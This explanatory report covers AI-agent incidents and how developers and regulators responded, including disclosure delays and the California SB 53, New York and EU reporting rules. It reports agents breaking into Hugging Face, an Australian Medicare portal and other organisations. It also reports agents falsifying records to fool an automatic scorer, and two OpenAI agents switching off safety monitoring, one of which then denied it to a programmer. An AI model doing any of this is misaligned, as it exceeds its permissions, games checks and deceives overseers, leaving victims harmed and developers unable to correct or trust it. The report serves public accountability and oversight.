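METR has described the access investigators would need for a thorough inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The August investigators had only some of that access.

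| Access that METR considers necessary | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | Most of the relevant activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

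A reader commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and wanted companies to be legally required to submit to an inquiry once an incident is severe enough. The investigation had neither. The outside investigators still had more access than any outsider had to OpenAI's records on the flattery update, and they corrected the company on a point of substance.

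### Other developers and other victims

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI announced its own case, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations, in incidents going back to April. Meta reported a similar incident on 5 August. Both companies may have already known and stayed quiet, or they may have searched their records only after seeing OpenAI's case.

Around 19 September, Google confirmed an incident from a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Three of its rivals had already come forward, so fear of being the only company with such a problem is a less likely reason for its silence. Google may have considered the incident too minor to announce.

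An intrusion in Australia was a better test of OpenAI's candour than the Hugging Face case because the victim had not already announced it, and OpenAI did considerably worse, taking longer to disclose it. On 18 June, the company's agents got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. At a hearing in October, it admitted that its response had been "not good enough".

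OpenAI's past approach to misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, may explain part of the difference. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying, "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question." Security teams routinely warn victims quickly, whereas researchers publish when they have findings to explain. An agent's break-in at a website could therefore end up in a technical report months later, even if nobody had decided to hide it.

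On 25 September, after the first six reports under its new disclosure framework, OpenAI said that agents had also used several American government websites in unexpected ways (Associated Press, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026).

The most revealing of these disclosures came on 20 October, when OpenAI reported that two agents doing ordinary programming work inside the company had switched off or removed safety monitoring on 3 and 6 October. One of them then denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) quotes the company as having no "satisfying explanation". Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen these events. The company published them within 17 days, with no cause or fix to report, whereas it had waited five to six months to explain the harmless goblins.

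| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | First disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | First signs in late May; link made on 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Unclear | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Meta's breakout | Unclear | Unclear | Meta, 5 August |
| Google's test | May | Unclear | Wall Street Journal, around 19 September |
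| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | OpenAI to the Australian government, 10 September |
| Disabled monitors | 3 and 6 October | By 20 October | OpenAI, 20 October |

### What California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. O’Melveny, a law firm, lists four kinds:

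- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model, if it results in death or injury;
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

The thresholds are high. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

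Developers have 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers that fail to report can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2027.

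The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Wijk and colleagues described the falsified records 16 days later. The deception clause might apply to these records, but the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff, and the state would also have to show an increased risk of catastrophe.

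The agent that removed its monitor in October and denied doing so comes closer, because it misled a human programmer during ordinary work. If OpenAI discovered the removal on the day it happened, the 15-day deadline was 21 October, one day after the company published its account. Whether OpenAI also filed a report with the state is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the law affected when it published.

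Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought it was a mistake that the law did not cover the attack. Legal researchers Arnold and Llerena argued that the attack showed a need for stronger duties to share information. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes that the company had opposed regulation in 2024, though the bill it opposed that year was SB 1047, a broader predecessor to SB 53 that the governor vetoed.

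OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare portal case. The quoted proposal would have made OpenAI more likely to notice its agents' behaviour in May, but would not have required it to tell the public what it had seen.

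### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours to file a report. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the laws of California and Illinois. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have covered a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if that behavior showed an increased risk of serious harm. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably still fall outside it.

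Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health and serious harm to property. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that adds deadlines, which Meta has refused to sign. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, including mental health.

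A cyberattack by agents fits the five-day category. OpenAI might argue that the main model was exempt, because the Act excludes research and testing of models before they go on the market. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model that ran about 5% of the agents. These reports are confidential too.

### Flattery and ranking under the same rules

California would almost certainly not have required OpenAI to report its flattery update of April 2025, even if SB 53 had been in force. GPT-4o may not have used enough computing to count as a frontier model, and no one had lost control of it in the usual sense, since it was behaving as OpenAI had trained it to. In Europe, OpenAI would have to report a death or serious illness that it had reason to suspect the flattery had caused, but not the general tendency to flatter. Some of the users who wrote to OpenAI that March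 were already in distress, so a strict reading of the European rules might have required the company to investigate sooner.

A change like Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking falls outside all these laws, because software that ranks posts is not a general-purpose model. In Europe it comes under the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year how their design, including their recommender systems, affects public debate, minors and mental health, among other things. They must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, and an independent auditor checks their compliance.

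Platforms have to publish these assessments, without confidential passages, within three months of receiving the audit. The first platforms finished theirs in August 2023, and the public could read them in November 2024. At that pace, an assessment of Facebook's January 2018 change would have appeared in spring 2019, more than two years before the Wall Street Journal's article. But Facebook would have written the assessment itself, and could have described the change as favourably as Zuckerberg did at the time.

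The Act's rules on research may matter more, because they let national regulators approve researchers to study these risks and require a platform to give them data. These researchers choose their own questions, while Wijk and colleagues needed an invitation and OpenAI's agreement on what to ask. Europe therefore gives outsiders a stronger right to investigate a social media feed than an AI agent that has broken into a company's systems.

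### The state's list of more than 80

Since SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, American officials have turned to older and more general laws. Alabama had opened an investigation by late August, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). In October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, and on 16 November he sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance.

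The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. But the September and October reports now look like a selection from a much longer list, and readers cannot tell how OpenAI chose which cases to include.

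Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding the rest. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it had cooperated constructively. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed its technical report, the independent investigation and the new disclosure framework as evidence of openness. He also complained that the state had singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer had found.

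He has a point, because the state based part of its case on OpenAI's October report on disabled monitors, which the company could have kept to itself. But OpenAI's agents carried out the largest known attack, and the state says it asked for the full list before it sued.

Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, although misleading public statements could add many more violations. OpenAI has more to lose from his other demands, which include giving up profits and changing how it tests models. No court has yet ruled on any of his demands.

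*California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. They could notice an incident as it happened, instead of reconstructing it from records weeks later. How much the public learns from them will depend on whether they can publish their findings without OpenAI's approval, which Wijk and colleagues could not do.
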